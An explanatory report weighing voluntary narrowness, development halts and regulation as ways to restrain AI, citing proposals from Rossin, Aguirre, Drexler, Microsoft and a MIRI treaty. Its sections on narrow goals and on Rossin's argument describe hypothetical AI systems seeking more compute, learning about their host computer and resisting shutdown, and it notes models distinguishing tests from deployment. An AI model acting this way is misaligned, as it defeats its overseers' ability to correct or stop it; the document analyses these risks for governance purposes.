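# Keeping AI narrow by voluntary restraint, halting development, or regulating it: which is more feasible?

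## What it means to limit the generality of AI, and three ways to do it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. A chess program can only play chess, while a large language model such as ChatGPT, which learns from a vast body of text, can draft a contract, find the bug in a program and explain a proof. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, compete to make them more capable still. Several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would far exceed people across the same range.

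Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. No one has solved it for superintelligent systems, and some people fear that a misaligned one would escape human control and perhaps kill everyone. They want to buy time but disagree about which way of doing so is realistic. *Strategies for keeping AIs narrow in the short term*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes asking the labs to keep their systems narrow until alignment is better understood, on the view that this would be easier to achieve than halting development or regulating it effectively. Whether that view is right depends partly on what the labs would be agreeing to, since "narrow" can mean several things.

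### Degrees of generality

Physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay against building AGI, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), distinguishes narrow from general-purpose AI in the usual way. Developers train a narrow system for one task or a small family of tasks, and must retrain it to do anything else. A general-purpose system does many things nobody trained it for, and can learn new tasks during use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI in much the same way.

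Yet the two works classify the same family of systems differently. Aguirre's examples of narrow AI include AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, while he counts MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play a range of board and video games, as general-purpose. The *Report* classifies AlphaFold 3, a later version that handles more kinds of molecule, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks like finding where a small molecule binds to a protein. Protein prediction is the sort of work people have in mind when they suggest that a lab could stay narrow and still do a great deal of good, but under the *Report*'s definition a lab with AlphaFold 3 is no longer narrow.

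Both classifications are defensible, because generality comes in degrees. Aguirre acknowledges this, calling the categories points on "continuous spectra". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers a scale of generality. A level 1 system, such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, masters a single task and cannot transfer its skill even to closely related tasks. A level 2 system handles a set of related tasks, as Waymo's self-driving cars do in driving. A level 3 system works across several domains that require different abilities. The paper gives this rating to ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two chatbots that are now years out of date. A level 4 system would handle most human cognitive domains, and a level 5 system would handle all of them.

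*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, contrasts this scale with an earlier Google DeepMind framework, "Levels of AGI", which had only two values for breadth: narrow and general. The graded scale is more useful to anyone who wants to limit generality, because they have to specify where the limit goes. An advocate could describe a limit at either level 2 or level 3 as keeping AI narrow, but the two would require very different things of labs. A limit at level 2 would take every general chatbot off the market, while a limit at level 3 would leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet on sale and require labs only to stop short of systems that cover most of what people can do.

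### Breadth, skill and independence

Generality is also distinct from capability, which is how well a system performs its tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the "Levels of AGI" framework treats performance as depth and generality as breadth, and grades autonomy separately from both. The framework ranks AlphaGo as a narrow "virtuoso", on a par with the top one per cent of skilled adults, and early ChatGPT as general but only "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person. Limiting a system's breadth therefore does not necessarily limit its skill, which accounts for much of the proposal's appeal. Aguirre thinks developers could probably train a narrow system to do nearly any discrete, well-defined human task better than a person can.

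Autonomy is how far a system pursues goals over many steps without human direction. It too can vary independently of breadth. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, which run from 0 to 5, a Waymo car scores 4 for autonomy and ChatGPT-3.5 only 2, although the chatbot is more general. They also score efficacy, which is how much a system can change in the world. A program that executes trades has more of it than one that only recommends them. Adding tools, such as control of a web browser, can raise a system's scores without changing the underlying model. A limit therefore has to specify whether it applies to the model or to the product a company builds around it.

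Aguirre worries about machines that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Only humans combine all three at present, and a machine that did so could replace people wholesale. As an alternative, Aguirre proposes "Tool AI", powerful systems that stay under human control because they do not combine all three. Some Tool AI could be fairly general. Making a system narrow is therefore one way to avoid the danger, but a lab could instead keep it general and limit its autonomy.

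The term "AGI" does not mark the edge of that zone very well. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Aguirre's "full" AGI performs essentially every cognitive task at or above the level of a top human expert, which no single human does. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, notes that people often use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable system. A lab's promise not to build AGI could therefore be far weaker than its audience supposes.

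### Narrow abilities and narrow goals

Commenters on the LessWrong post also noted that "narrow" can describe either what a system is able to do or what it pursues. One asked whether narrowness helps at all if a powerful enough and badly aligned optimiser leads to disaster however narrow it is.

A chess program has a narrow goal and narrow abilities. A system with general abilities could also have winning at chess as its only goal, but it could work out that more computing power would help it win and that it cannot win if someone switches it off, and it would have the means to act on both conclusions. The ordinary chess program can't do any of this because it can only make chess moves. So the commenter's worry is a strong objection to a plan that narrows only the goals, but a much weaker one to a plan that narrows the abilities, provided they stay narrow.

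Some proposals would limit an AI's goals. The Effective Altruism Forum post *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint* recommends that designers avoid giving AI agents expansive goals, meaning goals for which more is always better. That is a form of restraint, but a lab could follow the advice fully and still build a system able to do anything. The LessWrong proposal concerns a system's abilities rather than its goals.

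Breadth makes alignment harder mostly because it makes a system harder to check. Aguirre observes that a top chess program may make moves no human could predict, but will not generally do anything except play chess. With a general system, the domains it works in and the kinds of thing it does are also unpredictable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a person can grade a summarising program against summaries that humans wrote, but that plans that run over a long period and trade several values against one another are hard to grade this way. General systems also end up in settings nobody anticipated. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict risk in use, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment.

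Experiments provide some evidence too, though it is easy to read too much into it. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts the standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's skills carry over to a new situation but its intended goal does not. Researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. These agents were about as narrow as AI gets, so generality cannot have caused the fault. A narrow system can acquire the wrong goal and do little harm with it. A more general system encounters more unfamiliar situations in which its goal can go wrong, and has more ways to act on the wrong goal.

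### Who decides, and what they limit

People debating how to restrain AI usually consider three strategies. Under voluntary narrowness, each lab decides for itself how to limit the breadth of its systems. A lab that breaks its commitment breaks no law, but it risks its reputation and perhaps the loyalty of its staff. A halt stops the training of more capable systems, whether narrow or general, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The consequences of violating it depend on who imposes it. Under regulation, the legislature sets the limit, and violators face fines, the loss of permission to operate, or prison.

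The three options mix two separate choices, what to limit and who limits it. "Halt" concerns the first and "regulation" the second, so regulation can also be a way to keep AI narrow. Aguirre wants governments to cap the computation that labs use and to impose strict liability on developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so that they would pay for any harm even if no one had been careless. Developers of more limited systems would get a safe harbour from that liability.

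A halt can also be voluntary. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes two things a lab can do on its own. It can "burn a lead", spending a head start over its rivals on safety work, or it can drop out of the race, slowing or stopping even though it will fall behind.

A halt can also be combined with ordinary regulation and carry heavy penalties. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could be punished by up to 20 years in prison.

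| What the limit covers | The company binds itself | The state binds the company |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of abilities | A lab keeps its systems narrow, as the LessWrong post proposes | Aguirre's strict liability, with a safe harbour for more limited systems |
| Any further gain in capability | A lab drops out of the race | The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill |
| The rate of gains (pacing) | Labs slow down by their own decision | A law that sets the pace |
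| Safety conditions | Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves | Federal approval before deployment |

Pacing means slowing capability gains without stopping them. It doesn't keep AI narrow, because a lab that paces itself still builds general systems, only later. The idea gained prominence in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down so that risk prevention could keep up, and added that progress would "still seem fast". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within hours, before anyone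 had agreed on what "slow" meant.

Pacing also leaves open who decides. Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), covers both principles for legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The table's two columns also leave out an intermediate case, in which labs bind one another by agreement. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that the companies' proposals depend on collaboration and, to an extent, on government.

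### Adoption, obedience and effect

A measure is feasible if labs or legislatures would adopt it, the people it binds would obey it, and their obedience would reduce the danger. The objections Carlsmith takes up closely match these conditions: that serious restraint is very unlikely to happen, that parties to an agreement would secretly violate it or openly quit, and that restraint would fail in its purpose because others never joined. Restraint could even make things worse, and Carlsmith's main fears here are that it could concentrate power in a few hands or cede ground to authoritarian states.

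A measure can do well on one test and badly on another. The Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but if it did, the threat of prison would give people a strong reason to obey it. A lab can drop out of the race without anyone's vote, and obedience is hardly an issue while its leaders hold to the decision, but its rivals would continue and most of the danger would remain. The LessWrong post's case for narrowness is mainly about adoption, so even if it is correct, it leaves open whether people would obey the limits and how much the limits would reduce the danger.

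As a rough model, the chance that a measure works is the chance of adoption, times the chance of obedience if it is adopted, times the chance that it reduces the danger if it is obeyed. To use invented figures, a request with a 60% chance of adoption, a 30% chance of obedience and a 20% chance of effect succeeds 3.6% of the time. A law with chances of 10%, 70% and 60% succeeds 4.2% of the time, even though the request is six times as likely to be adopted. The model leaves out some benefits, since partial obedience may delay the danger and a failed campaign may make a later one easier. The three chances also affect one another. Carlsmith notes that people are less likely to set up a regime if they can foresee its failure, so doubts about obedience and effect also make adoption less likely.

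## The case for asking labs to keep AI narrow

Keeping AI narrow voluntarily requires less of the people who have to agree to it than a halt or a law would. They don't have to resign, shut anything down or wait for a legislature. *Strategies for keeping AIs narrow in the short term* relies on that advantage. Its author, who posts as Rossin and disclaims any particular expertise in AI safety, makes the argument in a few paragraphs, and several longer works supply much of what it leaves out.

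### Rossin's argument

Rossin starts from the bleak outlook of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone. On this view, labs will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to align it, and a poorly aligned AGI tends to destroy the world. The rest of the argument has five steps:

1. More time would help, because researchers could use it to develop a robust theory of alignment.
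2. Asking labs to stop completely, or getting governments to regulate effectively, is "doomed to fail".
3. Most top researchers will not stop work, but they might change their techniques if someone convinced them that AGI is extremely dangerous.
4. Some techniques would keep a capable system narrow.
5. So persuading researchers to use those techniques is a more plausible way to gain time.

Rossin supports step 3 by pointing out that the request lets researchers accept the danger without quitting their jobs. Rossin also offers some tentative suggestions for step 4, such as denying a model any memory of its training, but gives no support for step 2. The conclusion is modest, since persuasion could be more plausible than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Rossin also asks whether the strategy would gain enough time to matter.

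Much of the post concerns generality that developers never wanted. Rossin imagines a system that begins to explore for the sake of long-term reward, learns about the computer it runs on, and then tries to prevent its own shutdown. A researcher gives up nothing by preventing that, so step 3 looks easy. But the frontier labs want generality, so asking them not to build AGI on purpose is a far larger request than asking them to avoid building it by accident, unless they would lose less by staying narrow than they think.

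### What a narrow path would cost

There is a good argument that humanity, at least, would lose little if labs kept AI narrow. Nearly all useful technology so far has been specialised, and people don't see that as a defect. Self-driving vehicles, automated factories and cures for many diseases may all be possible without AGI. A system like AlphaFold, which speeds up medical research, may do more good than a chatbot that can talk about anything. A well-aligned superintelligence would presumably outdo any collection of specialised systems, but as long as nobody can align one, the alternative to narrow AI is an AGI that nobody controls.

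Aguirre makes a similar case in a chapter on what to build in place of AGI, *Engineering the future*, on the Keep The Future Human website. Physicists don't need an artificial nuclear physicist, since there are human ones, and they would make good use of better tools. Aguirre admits that some cures would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost". Waiting, however, keeps the option open. If AGI has some benefit that nothing else can provide, almost everyone can still have it later, whereas a fatal mistake is permanent. (People who die before the cures arrive are the obvious exception.)

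A company could still forgo a fortune by staying narrow, even if the world as a whole benefited. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for a prize on AI forecasts, disputes this. It predicts that, given equal data and computing power and a real business objective, a thousand specialised networks will beat a single AGI, which takes longer to train and check and is slower to answer. If that were right, companies would never bother with AGI. The essay also argues that a model whose parameters stay fixed after training cannot carry out a multi-stage plan, because it can't remember which steps it has completed. But today's agents have fixed parameters too, and they complete long tasks because the software around them keeps a record of what they have done.

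### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a far more developed account of how specialised systems could do general work. Drexler's model is called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). The reference entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for instance, takes a text, uses a limited amount of computation to translate it, returns the result and stops. An AGI agent would pursue open-ended goals with no such stopping point.

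The services become comprehensive because one of them develops new services. If a customer needs something no existing system does, the development service builds a system for it. Drexler wrote in slides on *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". No single system can do everything, but together they can keep taking on new tasks.

Drexler also claims that AGI agents "offer no compelling value" beyond what services provide, and that keeping to the services model is natural and practical as well as desirable. If this is true, it greatly strengthens Rossin's case, because labs would stay with bounded services out of self-interest and the request would only have to encourage what they already favoured.

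But the two proposals restrict different things. Rossin wants to stop a model from acquiring "a more general understanding than the programmer wants". Drexler thinks a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still keep safely to its task, and that such knowledge makes a translation system better. Drexler also expects CAIS to speed up progress, because its services would automate AI research. He thinks this would lead to superintelligent-level capability without a superintelligent agent, but he grants that the same services could help someone else build a dangerous agent. A lab that followed Drexler's advice could therefore shorten the period that Rossin wants to lengthen.

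The claim about self-interest has also held up poorly. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Drexler's report had left the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each job. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* goes further, seeing a trend towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity, roughly what Drexler argued against.

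Drexler disagrees. In his retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he finds that his abstract model fits reality quite well, although language models diverged far from anything he had anticipated. His more recent essays in *AI Prospects* still predict comprehensive specialisation, with even the generalist becoming a specialised role. He may be right, and each answer a chatbot gives can be described as a bounded service. But a lab that delivers all its services from one general model has already built the breadth that Rossin hoped it would avoid.

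### Bounded AI and the dangerous specialist

Bounded AI, a proposal from 2025, tries to specify what a safe limit would have to achieve, rather than assuming that labs will drift towards safe systems. It describes a space with one dimension for each capability an AI system might have. A lower threshold marks the combinations that would deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence, and an upper threshold marks those that would put a system beyond human control. Labs would build only systems that fall between the two thresholds. These systems would be very strong in some respects and weak in others. A drug-design system, for example, might have extensive knowledge of chemistry but no training on politics or society that could help it manipulate people.

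The existence of such a zone is a conjecture, and much depends on whether developers can build strong specialist systems that don't also acquire general reasoning. If they can, the proposal is a fairly good answer to the objection that a powerful, badly aligned optimiser is dangerous however narrow it is.

The objection conflates the danger that a system escapes control with the danger that people misuse it. Escape is unlikely while the system's abilities stay narrow. A drug-design system, for example, can do nothing with its designs until people decide to make them, so controlling it mostly means controlling its users, which is a difficult but familiar problem.

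The other danger lies within the system's own domain, where narrowness is no protection. A program that designs medicines may also be able to design poisons, and one that does only AI research may produce the system its developers promised not to build. Bounded AI therefore adds a second requirement, that developers be able to show that the system's effects will stay within acceptable limits inside and outside its domain, or that operators could interrupt it in time. Developers need stronger assurance when the possible damage is greater.

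Under this reply, labs would lose much of the help AI could give them with alignment research, even though the point of staying narrow was to allow more time for that research. The proposal rules out domains that people understand poorly and where mistakes could do great harm, and it counts the automation of alignment research among them. Bounded systems could still help with subtasks that people can check.

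### Aguirre's Tool AI

Aguirre draws autonomy, generality and intelligence as three overlapping circles. Tool AI can occupy any region except the one where all three overlap.

| Properties the system has to a high degree | Example |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | A program that bids in auctions |
| Generality | A small language model |
| Intelligence | AlphaGo |
| Autonomy and intelligence | A self-driving car |
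| Autonomy and generality | An unsupervised office assistant that runs on a weak language model |
| Generality and intelligence | An "oracle" that answers hard questions in any field but takes no action |
| All three | Full AGI or superintelligence |

In the diagram, the car and the office assistant are this report's examples, and the rest are Aguirre's. Systems with only one of the properties are the least worrying. Those with two are more useful but riskier, and would take serious effort to manage. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can hurt someone, and contrasts it with a pet tiger.

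Aguirre's proposal is more attractive to a lab than Rossin's because the lab could keep a general and very capable model as long as people made the important decisions. If a system did act by itself, Aguirre would want a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe the figure, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. Developers could also combine several limited components into a general and highly capable system, provided that people could monitor how the parts worked together. This resembles Drexler's idea and shares its weakness, which is that components that are harmless alone might together behave like the agent everyone was trying to avoid. Drexler himself lists the conditions for preventing this as a subject for further study.

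The offer has become less attractive to labs since Aguirre made it. In March 2025 autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, and companies were investing heavily in closing the gap. They have since closed much of it, and labs now sell general models as agents that work for hours without supervision. To stay out of the overlap, a lab may now have to withdraw a product it could once have simply chosen not to build.

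Aguirre wants governments to enforce the limit rather than relying on labs to accept the offer. So someone can agree entirely with Rossin about what labs should build and still reject step 2, the claim that effective regulation is doomed.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Of the large companies, Microsoft has come closest to choosing narrow AI for itself. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced a programme for "humanist superintelligence". He wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that the company wants systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", because specialised superintelligences should be easier to align and contain. He put it more bluntly in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), an article for Project Syndicate: "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence".

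The best example of how useful narrow AI can be is Microsoft's medical diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. It solved 85% of the case challenges that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes, while human doctors solved about 20% at most. But Suleyman describes MAI-DxO as an orchestrator, a program that coordinates other models. If those models are general, MAI-DxO is a narrow product that still depends on general AI.

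The first application on Suleyman's list is harder to reconcile with a domain limit. It is an AI companion for everyone, a very broad product that would help its users learn, act, be productive and feel supported. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports that Suleyman also told Business Insider that Microsoft must "train frontier models of all scales" at the state of the art to be self-sufficient. A company that meant to confine itself to medicine and energy would not need to do that.

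Microsoft's firmer commitments concern autonomy. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that the company will put human control first, even if that makes its AI less capable. Briefly's summary of the same interview, *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*, reports that Suleyman would deny such a system total autonomy, the ability to improve itself and the ability to set its own goals. A system could meet all three restrictions and still do almost any task its users gave it.

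Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page code will guide model development from 2027 and aims to keep humans in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes it as setting behavioural boundaries for the company's in-house models. Such boundaries need not limit how many kinds of task a model can do.

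In terms of Aguirre's diagram, Microsoft promises to hold back on autonomy but remains free to pursue generality and intelligence. The promise is a real restraint if the company keeps it. It shows that a large developer will volunteer for some limits, but it is poor evidence that one would volunteer for Rossin's limits.

### Do the other strategies' failures help this one?

Even if Rossin is right about step 2, and a halt and effective regulation are both hopeless, asking labs to keep AI narrow could also fail. Whether the failure of the other two is any reason for optimism about asking depends on why they fail.

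The strongest argument for asking labs to keep AI narrow, and a substantial one, is that a request avoids some of the obstacles to a halt. It needs no legislative majority or treaty, and one research team could begin tomorrow. If researchers resist a halt mainly because it would end their careers, Rossin's proposal removes that reason.

However, a lab that fears losing customers to a more capable rival has much the same reason to refuse to keep its AI narrow as to refuse a halt. The more strongly someone believes that competition would prevent a halt, the less they should expect labs to give up generality just because they are asked.

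Some invented figures illustrate the effect. Suppose two explanations of the labs' behaviour seem equally likely at first: researchers mainly fear for their jobs, or companies mainly fear their rivals. A halt has a 30% chance of adoption in the first case and 1% in the second, while a request for narrowness has a 60% chance in the first and 5% in the second. Now suppose we learn that no halt will happen. Fear of rivals becomes the more likely explanation, so the request's overall chance falls from 32.5% to about 28%, which is still far higher than the chance of a halt, now zero.

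Rossin's argument holds only if the obstacle is mostly about careers. Suleyman, who is more sympathetic to domain-specific systems than most people in that position, describes a "collective action problem" in which less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. Suleyman writes that overcoming it will take coordination across companies and governments.

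## The case for halting development

If every developer stopped at once, no lab would lose customers to a rival that kept going. A halt would therefore directly address the collective action problem Suleyman describes, so anyone who expects competition to keep labs from granting Rossin's request has a reason to consider a halt.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and have drafted a treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. They argue that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so nobody knows which training run will produce the first model that people cannot control. They would prefer to limit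 what models can do, but they can't measure that in advance, so their treaty would limit the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic.

A limit on the number of operations used in training is also simpler to state than a limit on breadth. Engineers can estimate before a training run how many operations (FLOP) it will use, while experts disagree about whether a program that predicts protein shapes is narrow.

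Their argument about partial limits is most relevant to Rossin's proposal. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to stop but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. A single lab that keeps its systems narrow would probably gain even less time, since its closest rival may be based nearby.

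None of this will persuade someone who thinks the danger is fanciful. The treaty's drafters think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt, and point out that the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. That is hard to dispute if 10% is anywhere near right. It is less clear that a halt would lower the risk, or that its drawbacks would be tolerable.

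### What advocates have asked for

The best-known demand is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published just over a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories, who now number 31,810, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write safety protocols that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", an ambitious goal for six months. No lab paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July.

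*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft of a more permanent measure, a worldwide moratorium on training AI with more than a set amount of computation. It borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed, calls for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there is scientific consensus and public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names an unusual group of signatories, including the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI.

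Many people can agree on the statement partly because it requires little now. The Future of Life Institute welcomed AI tools in its press release, and the prohibition covers only something that nobody had built. A lab could comply while training ever more capable models up to the threshold of superintelligence, and nobody knows where that threshold is. The statement therefore lacks the main advantage that Scher and colleagues claim for a halt.

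Scher and colleagues' own treaty sets a much lower limit. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, because otherwise developers could keep improving their models without using more computation.

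In March 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Sanders meant it to slow AI down and give Congress time to debate, but Fortune (2026) thought it unlikely to advance in either chamber. The bill's text, on the U.S. Senate website, quotes both of the Future of Life Institute's appeals. But pausing new data centres would not stop anyone from training a stronger model in an existing one. The later Sanders–Casar bill targets the models themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes the bill's sponsors describing its target as "AI oligarchs".

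In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and had advised several AI companies until hours earlier, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules but thinks the companies blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". Rossin expects a milder request to succeed where a halt would fail, whereas Hendrycks wants a halt because he thinks milder measures have failed.

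| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume | Narrow AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | No explicit exemption, but "not a pause on AI development in general" |
| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Once there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Unaffected |
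| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Possibly after decades, when alignment researchers have a long record of success | Exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Data-centre bill, March 2026 | Construction of new AI data centres | Once national safeguards exist | Affected if it needs a new data centre |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Superintelligence, permanently, and the most advanced development | For the most advanced development, once a new department has written safety rules | Outside the permanent ban |
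| Hendrycks, November 2026 | The biggest training runs | No date | Exemptions for models such as AlphaFold and voice models |

Under most of these proposals, a lab could still build narrow systems, as Rossin asks. It could usually keep selling its existing general systems too, but it couldn't train a more powerful general model.

The exemptions bring back some of the definitional problems that a FLOP limit was meant to avoid. Under the treaty, a technical body could let a medical system exceed even the 10²⁴ limit, and someone would have to decide whether a very large "medical" model was really a general one. But that question would arise only for large runs, whereas a lab that promises to stay narrow faces it with everything it builds.

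### What the time would be for

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that current AI models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thought pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He compared studying the alignment of 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, since those models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks.

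Amodei wants to gain that time by pacing development, but the argument supports a halt about equally well. If existing models offer researchers a great deal to study, they can study them without anyone training a stronger one.

The best reason to prefer pacing is that some faults may appear only in more capable systems, and researchers can't learn to correct faults they never see. Scher and colleagues agree that the hardest problems will probably appear late, but they count this against pacing, because by then humanity might be unable to recover from a failure. The disagreement is about whether a system can be advanced enough to show the hard problems and still weak enough to study safely, which nobody knows.

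Labs could use a halt for work that would be worth doing even if alignment research made no progress. Hendrycks suggests that they could make their current models more reliable, fix the weaknesses that let users get a model to break its rules, and help patch critical infrastructure.

The length of halt needed to solve alignment depends on who does the research. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can do most of it. A few years could then be very productive, but only if the halt's rules left researchers plenty of computing power and access to capable models. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGIs would be either capable or trustworthy enough for the work. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence until people are clever enough to solve the problem. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade.

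### How much delay is worth its cost

Even if a halt works perfectly, some people will die before a safe superintelligence can provide the cures that would have saved them. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, examined this drawback in a 2026 paper that Carlsmith discusses. Counting only the interests of people now alive, Bostrom finds that generally only short delays are worthwhile, perhaps a few years at most once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. This holds even if the initial risk from superintelligence is 99%, because the value of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls.

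For a single year the arithmetic is simple. Let *r* be the chance that a superintelligence built today would kill everyone, *m* the chance that a person dies of something else during the year, and *d* the amount by which a year's work would lower *r*. If developers build now, the person survives with probability 1 − *r*. If they wait a year, the probability is (1 − *m*)(1 − *r* + *d*). Waiting is better when

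*d* > *m*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *m*)

The same formula applies to civilisation if *m* is the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic.

Carlsmith puts *m* at 0.75% for individuals, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, and at 0.1% for civilisation. Bostrom uses 2.5% for individuals, assuming the average person has 40 years left. The last column below is based on a starting AI risk of 20% and an invented rate of reduction, in which each year of research removes a quarter of the remaining risk.

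| Background risk per year | Fall needed if AI risk is 20% | Fall needed if AI risk is 90% | Years of delay worth having |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (civilisation) | 0.08 percentage points | 0.01 points | 14 |
| 0.75% (individuals, Carlsmith) | 0.60 points | 0.08 points | 7 |
| 2.5% (individuals, Bostrom) | 2.05 points | 0.26 points | 3 |

On Carlsmith's figures, the fall in AI risk needed to justify waiting is less than one percentage point a year. Carlsmith thinks this is quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. For a short delay, 0.75% also looks like a better figure than 2.5%, because it counts the people who would actually die in the meantime. The higher the present risk, the smaller the improvement needed, because someone who will probably die on launch day loses little by postponing it.

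The formula favours haste by assuming that a safe superintelligence would immediately end every other cause of death, but it favours delay by assuming that the halt starts and stops on schedule. If research makes no progress, *d* is zero and every year of waiting is a loss, which is roughly Amodei's complaint about 2023. The background risk could also rise during a halt, for instance if existing AI made it easier to engineer a pandemic.

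Carlsmith therefore objects to advocates who want something like a formal proof of safety before a halt ends. A similar objection applies to the October 2025 statement, because the broad scientific consensus it calls for could easily take longer than seven years, or even fourteen, and by then the wait might be doing more harm than good.

### Catching up when a halt ends

A halt might also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities once it ends. While nobody trains large models, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods. A lab could then use the accumulated chips and methods in one enormous training run, and capabilities that would have arrived over several years would arrive together, before anyone had adapted to them.

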